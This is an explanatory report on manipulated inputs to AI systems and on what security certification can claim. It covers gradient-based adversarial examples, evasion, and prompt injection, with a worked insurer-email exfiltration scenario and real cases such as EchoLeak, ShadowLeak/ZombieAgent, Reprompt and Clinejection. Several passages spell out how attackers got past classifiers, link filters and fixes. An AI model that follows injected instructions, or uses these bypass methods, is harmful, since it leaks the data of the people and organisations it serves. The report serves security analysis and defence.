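# Manipulated inputs to AI systems and the difficulty of certifying security against them

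## What is a manipulated input, and what does a security certificate claim?

A manipulated input is any input that an attacker chooses in order to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system act against its operator's intent. It can be a photograph, a sound recording, a program file or a sentence in an email. The attacker does not need a stolen password or access to the operator's computers, because the input arrives through an ordinary channel such as a camera, an upload form or an inbox. Organisations that buy or run AI systems want some assurance that the systems will resist such inputs. For many kinds of equipment, the familiar assurance is a certificate, a written statement by an independent body that the equipment meets stated requirements. Security researchers and certification bodies, however, mean different things by "certified".

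Researchers call the field adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on a model already in use. In data poisoning, a training attack, the attacker plants or alters some of the examples the model learns from. In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker sends queries to a finished model and builds a working copy from the answers. Neither counts as a manipulated input, because poisoning happens before the model is in use and extraction does not require the model to misbehave.

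The boundary between manipulated inputs and data poisoning is a bit unclear. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard for AI systems from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, extends "data poisoning" to include tampering with documents that a system looks up while it runs. If we classify attacks by when they happen, a doctored document in a company's search index is a manipulated input, because it was planted after the model's training ended.

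### The kinds of manipulated input

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers made a model misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. If *f* is the model and *x* the original input, the attacker looks for an *x′* close to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*). The attack is "targeted" if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give (for example, classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign) and "untargeted" if any wrong answer will do.

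Whether a change counts as slight depends on how it is measured. For images, the measure is normally a distance between pixel values. Text has no such obvious measure. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which changes nearly every character but preserves the meaning.

**Evasion** means using manipulated inputs to get past a model that detects or classifies, such as a malware scanner. An attacker changes a malicious program's file until the scanner rates it harmless, while keeping the program working. Researchers have done this to the commercial AI malware detector from the security company Cylance, though Vassilev and colleagues list the case as a demonstration, not a crime. Attackers also try to evade identity checks. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me, which several US state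 agencies used to verify people, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it, including some by people wearing masks or presenting pictures or videos of somebody else.

A mask is not a slight change, so evasion and adversarial examples overlap but are not the same. "Adversarial example" describes how the attacker made the input, while "evasion" describes its purpose. (Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" more widely, for any attack with adversarial examples on a deployed model, including the road signs.) Real attackers often don't try to be subtle. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had flagged as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

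**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots and office assistants. The operator of such a system gives it standing instructions in ordinary language, called the system prompt. The attacker adds other instructions to the model's input to override what the operator intended. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

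Suppose a company runs an assistant that can read and send its employees' email. In a **direct** prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, an employee tells the assistant to disregard its rules and show the salary file. A "jailbreak" is a direct attack on a model's restrictions, for instance to get it to write something its developer has forbidden. In an **indirect** prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the model retrieves. For example, an outsider sends an employee an email containing a line that tells any assistant processing the message to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. Later, the employee asks the assistant to summarize the inbox. If the attack works, the assistant sends the invoices, although the outsider never had an account on the system and the employee asked for nothing improper.

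### Threat models and success rates

The claim "this scanner resists evasion" has no definite meaning without a **threat model**, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The examples above might have the following threat models.

| Attacker | Knows | Can change | Wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware author | The scanner's verdict on any file submitted to it | The file, so long as the program still runs | A "harmless" verdict |
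| Impostor at an online identity check | What the check asks a person to do | Whatever is in front of the camera | Acceptance as someone else |
| Vandal with stickers | Perhaps nothing about the particular car | The face of the sign, but not the light or the viewing angle | A misread sign |
| Sender of a rigged email | That the recipient probably uses an assistant | The text of the message | The invoices |

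Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for instance, know the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into wrong behaviour (an integrity violation), loss of service, exposure of private information and, for systems that generate content, misuse that the owner has tried to block.

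Researchers disagree about how useful the white-box assumption is. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues closely read 323 academic papers for *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review for the UK government of literature up to December 2023. They found white-box attacks in 60% of the papers and called such threat models unrealistic. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the assumption is very strong but defend it as a way of testing against the worst case. I think both have a point, but about different inferences. A defence that holds against someone who knows everything about the system will also hold against someone who knows less. But a white-box attack that succeeds in a laboratory is weak evidence that an outsider could have carried it out.

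An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the model. An **adaptive attack** is one designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence under test. If a vendor adds a filter for suspicious emails, a tester who studies the filter and rewrites the emails to get through is using an adaptive attack, while a tester who only replays last year's attacks is not.

Testers usually report the outcome as an **attack success rate**, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two measures can give very different numbers. Suppose an assistant falls for 5% of rigged emails, and an attacker sends 20 of them in one task, each with an independent chance of working. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A vendor could truthfully report 5% per attempt and a critic 64% per task for the same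 assistant. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the second figure could be lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

### Requirement, test, certificate

The certification vocabulary comes largely from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). **Conformity assessment** is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, and it can conclude that the requirements are not met.

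Assessing a bicycle helmet shows the steps. Someone first states a requirement, such as that the helmet must soften a blow to the head. A laboratory then runs a test, which ISO/IEC defines as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. Here, the laboratory drops the helmet onto an anvil from a fixed height and records the shock inside. Turning this measurement into a pass or fail requires an **acceptance criterion**, the result a system must achieve to pass, which here would be a maximum shock. Someone then reviews the results, decides whether the helmet has met the requirement and, if it has, issues a statement saying so.

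Some things cannot be assessed with a drop test and are audited instead. An auditor gathers information about the object from sources such as documents and interviews, then judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. ISO/IEC allow requirements to be detailed or general, and more general requirements leave more to the auditor's judgement.

A statement of conformity issued by the manufacturer is a declaration. **Certification** is a written statement by an independent body that the requirements are met. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page for the public, uses "third party conformity assessment" as another name for it. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company cannot be "certified by ISO". Separate certification bodies issue them. An accreditation body may confirm that a certification body is competent, but this is not compulsory. ISO's *How to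 become a certification body* recommends a standard for bodies that certify management systems and lets them choose whether to seek accreditation. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

ISO/IEC's list of what a certificate can cover includes products, processes, services, data, designs, persons and whole organisations. A product certificate covers how one product behaves or how its maker built it. A **management-system certificate** covers how an organisation runs its processes. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) explains that a certification body issues one by auditing the organisation's management system against a standard such as ISO 9001, which deals with quality management. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the accreditation bodies' former world association, says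 that people most often associate certification with management-system standards. One of these, ISO/IEC 27001, covers information security. When a software company announces that it "is certified" for security, it matters first whether an auditor examined the company or the software, because a firm can run its processes very well and still sell a scanner that a slightly altered file can fool.

Some standards cannot support a certificate. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, offers guidance but contains no requirements that an auditor could check a company against. ANSI issued its notice because companies could not be certified to it.

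Under European law, a **harmonised standard** is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, it gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may take another route, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements. The CEN-CENELEC draft is intended to become a harmonised standard. The Commission requested it to support the cybersecurity requirement in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and an annex explains how the text relates to the law. The draft went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. At that stage it creates no presumption of conformity, and its cover carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard.

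Neither a standard nor a certificate guarantees that nothing will go wrong. The risk that remains after all chosen measures are in place is called the **residual risk**, and the drafters at CEN-CENELEC openly accept that it will not be zero for AI systems. Somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends too much on how the system is used.

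### Two meanings of "certified"

In machine-learning research a "certified" model is one that comes with a proof. A **robustness certificate** is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a distance *r*, it guarantees that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*.

A security certificate guarantees that no attacker, however clever or well informed, can change the model's answer by altering the input within a set distance of the original. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues contrast such "certifiable" defences with empirical ones, which have only experiments to support them. Some methods give the guarantee with a stated probability of error.

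The guarantee is strong but narrow. It holds for one model, around one input, up to distance *r* under one way of measuring distance. A proof about faint changes spread over every pixel of a road sign does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. The guarantee also does not establish that the model's original answer was right. A researcher or a piece of software computes the certificate from the model itself, without an auditor.

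An auditor's certificate rests on an independent body's judgement that something, often a company, met a list of requirements on the dates of the audit. Unlike a robustness certificate, it involves no theorem, so a company can hold one for years without anyone proving anything about its models. A model can also have a robustness certificate even if no auditor has ever seen it.

### What certification needs

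A buyer can learn something about manipulated inputs from an auditor's certificate only if the requirement is checkable, the system stays the same after testing, and the test result carries over to real attackers. "Resists manipulation" is checkable only with a threat model, a way of counting successes and an acceptance criterion, so that two competent auditors looking at the same system would reach the same verdict. People take the second condition for granted with helmets, where the test result still applies because the helmet in the shop is the same as the one in the laboratory. The third condition is harder to meet in security than in most product testing, whatever the technology. Dropping a helmet onto an anvil is a fair stand-in for a fall because falls don't target the helmet's weak spot. An attacker searches for weak spots and can read the test procedure before deciding what to try.

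## How can a manipulated input change what an AI system does?

An attacker can often calculate where an image classifier's weak spot is, using the same mathematics that trained the classifier. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which use millions of adjustable numbers called weights to turn the numbers in a picture into a score for each possible label. During training, a program measures how wrong the scores are as a single number, the **loss**. It then computes the **gradient** of the loss, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

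To attack a trained network, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. The gradient shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would make the network's answer worse.

### The gradient attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". For a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network label *x* + *r* as *l*. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they used an optimisation program that keeps both *r* and the loss for the wrong label small. They found such a change for every picture they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

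Random noise is much less effective than deliberate manipulation. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly when the images were adversarially altered with about a sixteenth as much distortion.

The 2013 search was slow. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

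*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, θ stands for the weights, *y* is the correct label and ∇ₓ *J* is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Setting ε to a quarter of the range from black to white leaves a handwritten digit readable, but a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network, on a photograph with a much smaller ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

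A larger step does not necessarily fool the network more often. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the one-step method makes a network misclassify around 63–69% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, across values of ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the original picture, so a long step in that direction can fail to cause an error. To avoid this, an attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and repeat, pulling back any pixel that moves more than ε from its original value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes this repeated version to work from 2016, along with a targeted version that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the right one.

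### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear model takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "something else". One photograph of a stop sign scores +0.5.

The attacker can change each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. They darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer detects a stop sign.

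Now suppose someone changes every pixel by the same 0.01 but tosses a coin for each pixel's direction. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net effect is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which leaves the score around 0.49 or 0.51. Flipping the answer would take a deviation 50 times the typical one, which will not happen by chance. If a vendor shows that a classifier tolerates random noise, that is therefore very little evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

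In general, with *n* input values, weights of average size *m* and a change of ε per value, the aligned change moves the score by ε*mn* and the random one by roughly ε*m*√*n*. The aligned change therefore moves the score √*n* times as far, and this ratio grows with the size of the input. It is 100 in the example and nearly 390 for a small colour photograph with 150,000 values.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that this also explained why deep networks are vulnerable. Engineers build these networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train, and on this view the same near-linearity makes the networks easy to attack. The explanation became popular, partly because the attack derived from it worked so well. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly between a picture and its adversarial version,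 and found that it was false. The path between the two crossed several linear regions, and the network's response had more bends along the attack direction than along random directions. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is typical of a family of image networks. The attack works whichever explanation is right, because it needs only a gradient that points roughly the right way, and experiments show that the gradient usually does.

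### Attacking a model from outside

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which most companies keep to themselves. An outsider has two ways around this.

The first relies on **transfer**, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network and fed them to a smaller one, which got 20.3% of them wrong. The larger network got 6.6% wrong when the digits were made for the smaller one. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks, hoping their individual errors would cancel out. Adversarial examples aimed at just one of the twelve still fooled the whole group 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for examples aimed at all of them. The twelve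 shared a design and differed only in the random choices made during training, which makes transfer easier. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one model tends to fool the others.

An attacker can train or download a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the real target. An attacker who can submit many files may need only a small share of them to fool the target.

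The second way is to query the target itself. If an online service returns a score, the attacker can change one pixel slightly, resubmit the picture and see how the score changes. Doing this for every pixel gives an estimate of the gradient without access to the weights. For the 10,000-pixel picture above, this naive procedure would take about 10,000 queries per step, which an operator might notice. If the service returns only a verdict, each response reveals less, so the attacker usually needs more queries.

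### A hidden instruction in a claims email

Misleading a language model often requires no mathematics at all, because the attacker can simply write an instruction.

A language model works on **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the sequence of tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Everything the model works with has to be in this sequence, including the operator's system prompt, the user's request and any text the assistant has retrieved. Special tokens mark where each part begins and ends, but they are in the same sequence. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, said in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that there is no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between these parts.

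An insurer's claims department might use a language model assistant that can read the claims inbox, look up customers' files and send email. Its system prompt instructs it to help the claims handlers. An attack on it might go as follows.

1. A fraudster emails the insurer a claim for a flooded kitchen. Below the signature is a sentence in white letters on a white background. It asks for another customer's file to go to an outside address.
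2. The next morning, a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the new claims.
3. The assistant's software fetches the emails and converts them to plain text. This removes the colour, so the hidden sentence now looks like any other. The text joins the token sequence, after the system prompt and the handler's request.
4. The model produces its next tokens. If the attack works, they form a request to open the other customer's file. The model cannot open anything by itself, but the software around it carries out the request with the access rights the insurer gave the assistant.
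5. The contents of the file join the sequence. The model produces another request, this time to email them to the outside address, and the software sends the message.
6. The model writes the summary. The handler gets a tidy list of claims and has no reason to suspect anything.

Conventional security checks would find nothing wrong here, because the database gave a file to an assistant that was entitled to it and the mail server delivered a properly addressed message. An assistant that could only write summaries would at worst have written a false one, so the abilities an operator grants matter a great deal. Attackers have already used prompt injection on commercial products, for instance to steal secrets through the programming assistant GitHub Copilot (The Record, *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*).

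### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Many security engineers think they have met this problem before, in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Early websites often pasted whatever a visitor typed into a search box into an SQL command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could get the database to run it and, for example, return all its records. SQL injection also comes from mixing up instructions and data.

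Programmers can prevent it with a **parameterised query**. The program first sends the database a complete command with an empty slot, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". The database determines what the command does before the visitor's text goes into the slot. Whatever the text contains, the database can only compare it with the names it holds, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee any particular attack.

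Language models have no separate slot for data, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which doesn't disclose most of its staff's surnames. He argues that a database processes commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all of its input. Developers can mark an email as data, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for suspicious phrases. In his view, these measures impose a distinction between commands and data on a technology that doesn't inherently have one. He is particularly sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

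The insurer's assistant shows why the separation is hard. A summary has to depend on the email, so the email's text must be able to influence the output, but the insurer wants it to influence only what the summary contains. A parameterised query can enforce a restriction like that because the database does the same narrow job with every name. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent restriction for a model that has to read free text and select what matters.

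David C suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a **confused deputy** is a program that is tricked into using its access rights for someone who has fewer. Here, the assistant can open customer files that the fraudster cannot. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf each request comes. The insurer's software cannot make this check, because the model's request to open a file carries no record of whether the handler's words or the fraudster's prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and regards prompt injection as a residual risk that operators can reduce but not remove. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

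His argument is based on how current models work and is not a mathematical proof. He says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a remedy like the one for SQL. Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the list of numbers that represents each data token inside the model, so the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in an email. The resulting models separated instructions from data much better and resisted more of the attacks in standard benchmarks, even without special safety training. This weakens the claim that a language model can have no inherent distinction between the two. But the rest of the network still has to learn what to do with the rotated tokens, and a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the model will never follow instructions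 in data, whereas a database can be set up so that it cannot run a visitor's text.

### Training models to rank instructions

The main defence inside the model is training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed teaching a model to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above text returned by tools such as a web search. They generated examples to train the model to follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher one, such as a user asking a sales assistant to speak Spanish, and to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent when it doesn't fit. Trained this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks considerably better, including kinds that were missing from the training examples, but it also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely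 still vulnerable" to powerful attacks.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, took this further with a newer model, GPT-5-Mini. During training, a second model repeatedly wrote attacks, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them based on the results. On a fixed set of prompt injections, GPT-5-Mini resisted 44% of the attacks before this training and all of them afterward. An insurer who saw only that result might conclude that the problem was solved.

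Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to try to make the models break a higher-ranking rule, such as one to keep a password secret. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task. The attackers could see what failed and try again.

| System under attack | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
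| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second model checking the answers | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The training cut the attackers' success rate per task by two thirds, even though the attackers tried harder. Persistent attackers still succeeded on more than one task in nine.

Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly might leak the insurer's file. Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure that starts with all possible responses and goes down the ranks, keeping only the responses that satisfy each instruction. It skips any instruction that would leave no responses. The fraudster's sentence need not conflict with any other instruction, since an assistant can summarise the claims and also send a file. Unless the system prompt forbids sending files outside the company, the procedure allows the fraudster's instruction. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem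 by training their model to ignore every instruction it found on a web page or in a tool's output. A claims department can't easily do the same, because its emails are full of legitimate requests, such as to use a new postal address or to send a copy of the policy.

The ranking also works only if the model assigns each piece of text to the right rank. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models do this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put identical passages between different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity alone which marker surrounded the text. They then applied the classifier to sentences written in the style of a user but marked as tool output. In the four models they examined, the style of the text affected the internal activity more than the marker did. The classifier's average scores for user text were 76–88%,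 while its score for tool output never exceeded 20%.

Ye and colleagues next ran 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak a file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most. They conclude that models resist known attacks largely because they have memorised what those attacks look like, which would explain why a model can pass a fixed test and fail against people who adapt their attacks. They tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

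Training can even make a labelling mistake more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to prioritise high-ranking text will also give more weight to text wrongly labelled as high-ranking. If the insurer's software mistakenly filed an incoming email under the handler's messages, this training would make the model more likely to follow the fraudster's sentence.

The gradient attack also works on text. The defences StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions between special markers for data, and filter those markers out of incoming text so that nobody can forge them. Both reduced the success of known handwritten attacks to nearly zero. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) criticised the developers for testing mainly with a single injected instruction, which asked the model to print a fixed phrase. Pandya, Labunets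 and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, then attacked both defences with full access to the models' weights. Tokens cannot change by a small amount the way pixels can, and an attacker cannot try every combination, because 25 positions with 100,000 possible tokens each allow 10¹²⁵. Their attack uses gradients to find tokens that draw the model's internal attention towards the injected instruction. Against SecAlign, the stronger of the two defences, it succeeded in 75% of cases on one model and 57% on another.

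The insurer's fraudster could not do this directly to a model whose weights are secret. But an attacker can write an email more freely than they can alter a photograph, where too large a change becomes visible. Pandya and colleagues note that text has no such natural limit. They found that attacks generally succeeded more often as more tokens were added, and a claims email can run to several pages without looking odd.

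## What harm have manipulated inputs done to organisations?

Manipulated inputs have harmed real organisations, but far less often than the number of published attacks might suggest. Most of the well-known cases are the work of researchers who told the vendor first. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a collection of supposedly "real-world" attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the US research organisation MITRE. It repeatedly found the same problem: academics had attacked production systems without malice, so it was unclear who would want to do the same to cause harm.

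It therefore helps to sort cases into three grades. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model in an experiment, as with the road-sign stickers described earlier. A flaw in a live product is a weakness that someone has demonstrated in a system customers use. In an attack with a victim, an outsider uses such a weakness against an organisation that has not agreed to it.

| Case | Grade | Manipulated input | Result |
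| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cylance malware scanner, 2019 | Flaw in a live product | Malware with text from a video game added | Scanner rated it harmless |
| Car camera, 2020 | Flaw in a live product | Speed limit sign with a strip of tape | Camera read 35 as 85 |
| Shanghai tax system, reported 2021 | Attack with a victim | Animated photographs of strangers | False tax invoices |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Flaw in a live product | Email | Researchers extracted internal data |
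| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, 2025 | Flaws in a live product | Email | Researchers extracted mailbox data |
| Reprompt, 2026 | Flaw in a live product | Link to a chatbot | Researchers extracted a user's data |
| Cline, 2026 | Attack with a victim | Title of a bug report | Unwanted software on users' computers |
| Planted AGENTS.md file, 2026 | Attack stopped before it did harm | Text file in the Downloads folder | Security software blocked a malicious package |

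### Scanners and cameras

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge program files. Skylight's researchers had found that the product was biased in favour of a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. The researchers copied strings of text from the game's main program and added them to the end of known malware. The malware was otherwise unchanged, but the scanner now rated most of it harmless.

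CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, or 50% by Cylance's own count. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and released a fix within three days. The fix checked files for tampering, made the model detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance considered the flaw fully repaired, but CERT/CC did not expect an easy solution and thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room for manipulation. It advised customers to add other layers of detection.

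In the best-known attack on a car's camera, in 2020, the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85, and a car whose cruise control followed the signs began to speed up until the driver braked. The test endangered only McAfee's own testers. They had started with stickers computed to fool a model and simplified them until one strip of tape was left. Mobileye said its newer cameras could handle such signs, but neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced a repair for the older ones.

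Fraud against face verification has had real victims. In 2021, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Shanghai prosecutors had charged two people with defeating the face check of a government tax system. They had bought high-quality photographs and personal details of strangers, and animated the photographs so that the faces blinked and nodded. A doctored phone then sent this video to the face check in place of its camera feed. Once inside, they used a shell company to issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan, or $76 million. That figure is the total written on the invoices, not a measure of what the state or anyone else lost. The known response was a prosecution. A technical fix would have to establish that the video came from a real camera, because a face that moves on request no longer proves that a living person is present.

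### Assistants that leaked data

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. The security firm Aim Security discovered that an outsider could extract a company's data by sending an employee a single email. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot looked up the email to answer it. The employee didn't need to click on anything.

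*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at the assistant, so Aim worded the email as a request to the human reader to compile confidential project files "for compliance" and leave the email out of the answer. Copilot could not send messages, so the instructions had it include an image in its answer, with the confidential data written into the image's web address. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed a format that puts the address separately below the text. The program showing the answer then automatically tried to load the image, which meant sending the address, and the data in it, to whoever ran the server. The program could load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any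 address it received.

Copilot thus leaked data even though it had no tool for sending it. Operators assessing what an assistant can do need to include what the surrounding software does with its answers, even displaying a picture.

Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, and the only people known to have extracted data were the researchers. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Collard (2026), who works for a security training vendor, goes further in *Beware the poisoned prompt*. She describes EchoLeak as a "devastating reality" in which users lost documents while reading their morning briefing, but no such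 case is on record.

Severity scores rate how bad an attack could be, not whether one took place. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

A similar flaw in ChatGPT shows how an attacker can get around a repair. The security vendor Radware found that an email with invisible text could instruct ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to Gmail, to collect sensitive data from the inbox and open a web address with the data added to it. Radware called this ShadowLeak. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing in its own logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. After that, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it found them.

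By September, Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, had found a way around the first fix. His email supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the addresses in order. OpenAI fixed this version, ZombieAgent, in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The first fix had blocked one way of getting data out, but the agent could still follow instructions in an email. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

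Reprompt, an attack that the security firm Varonis published in January 2026, affected the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. The victim had to click once on a genuine Copilot link whose address contained an instruction. Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the instruction told it to do everything twice. The attacker's server then sent follow-up questions, such as where the user lived, even after the user had closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which never affected companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot (The Hacker News, *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot*, 2026).

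### The attack on Cline

The best-documented attack on an AI agent in 2026 that had victims began with a bug report. Cline, a company that makes a programming assistant of the same name, develops the software publicly on the website GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a bug. In December 2025, Cline began using an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude to sort these reports. The title of each report went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

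The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes writing a title that looked like an error message and asked the reader to install a helper tool before continuing. In his tests on a copy of Cline's project, the agent installed the tool every time, and so ran whatever code he had put there.

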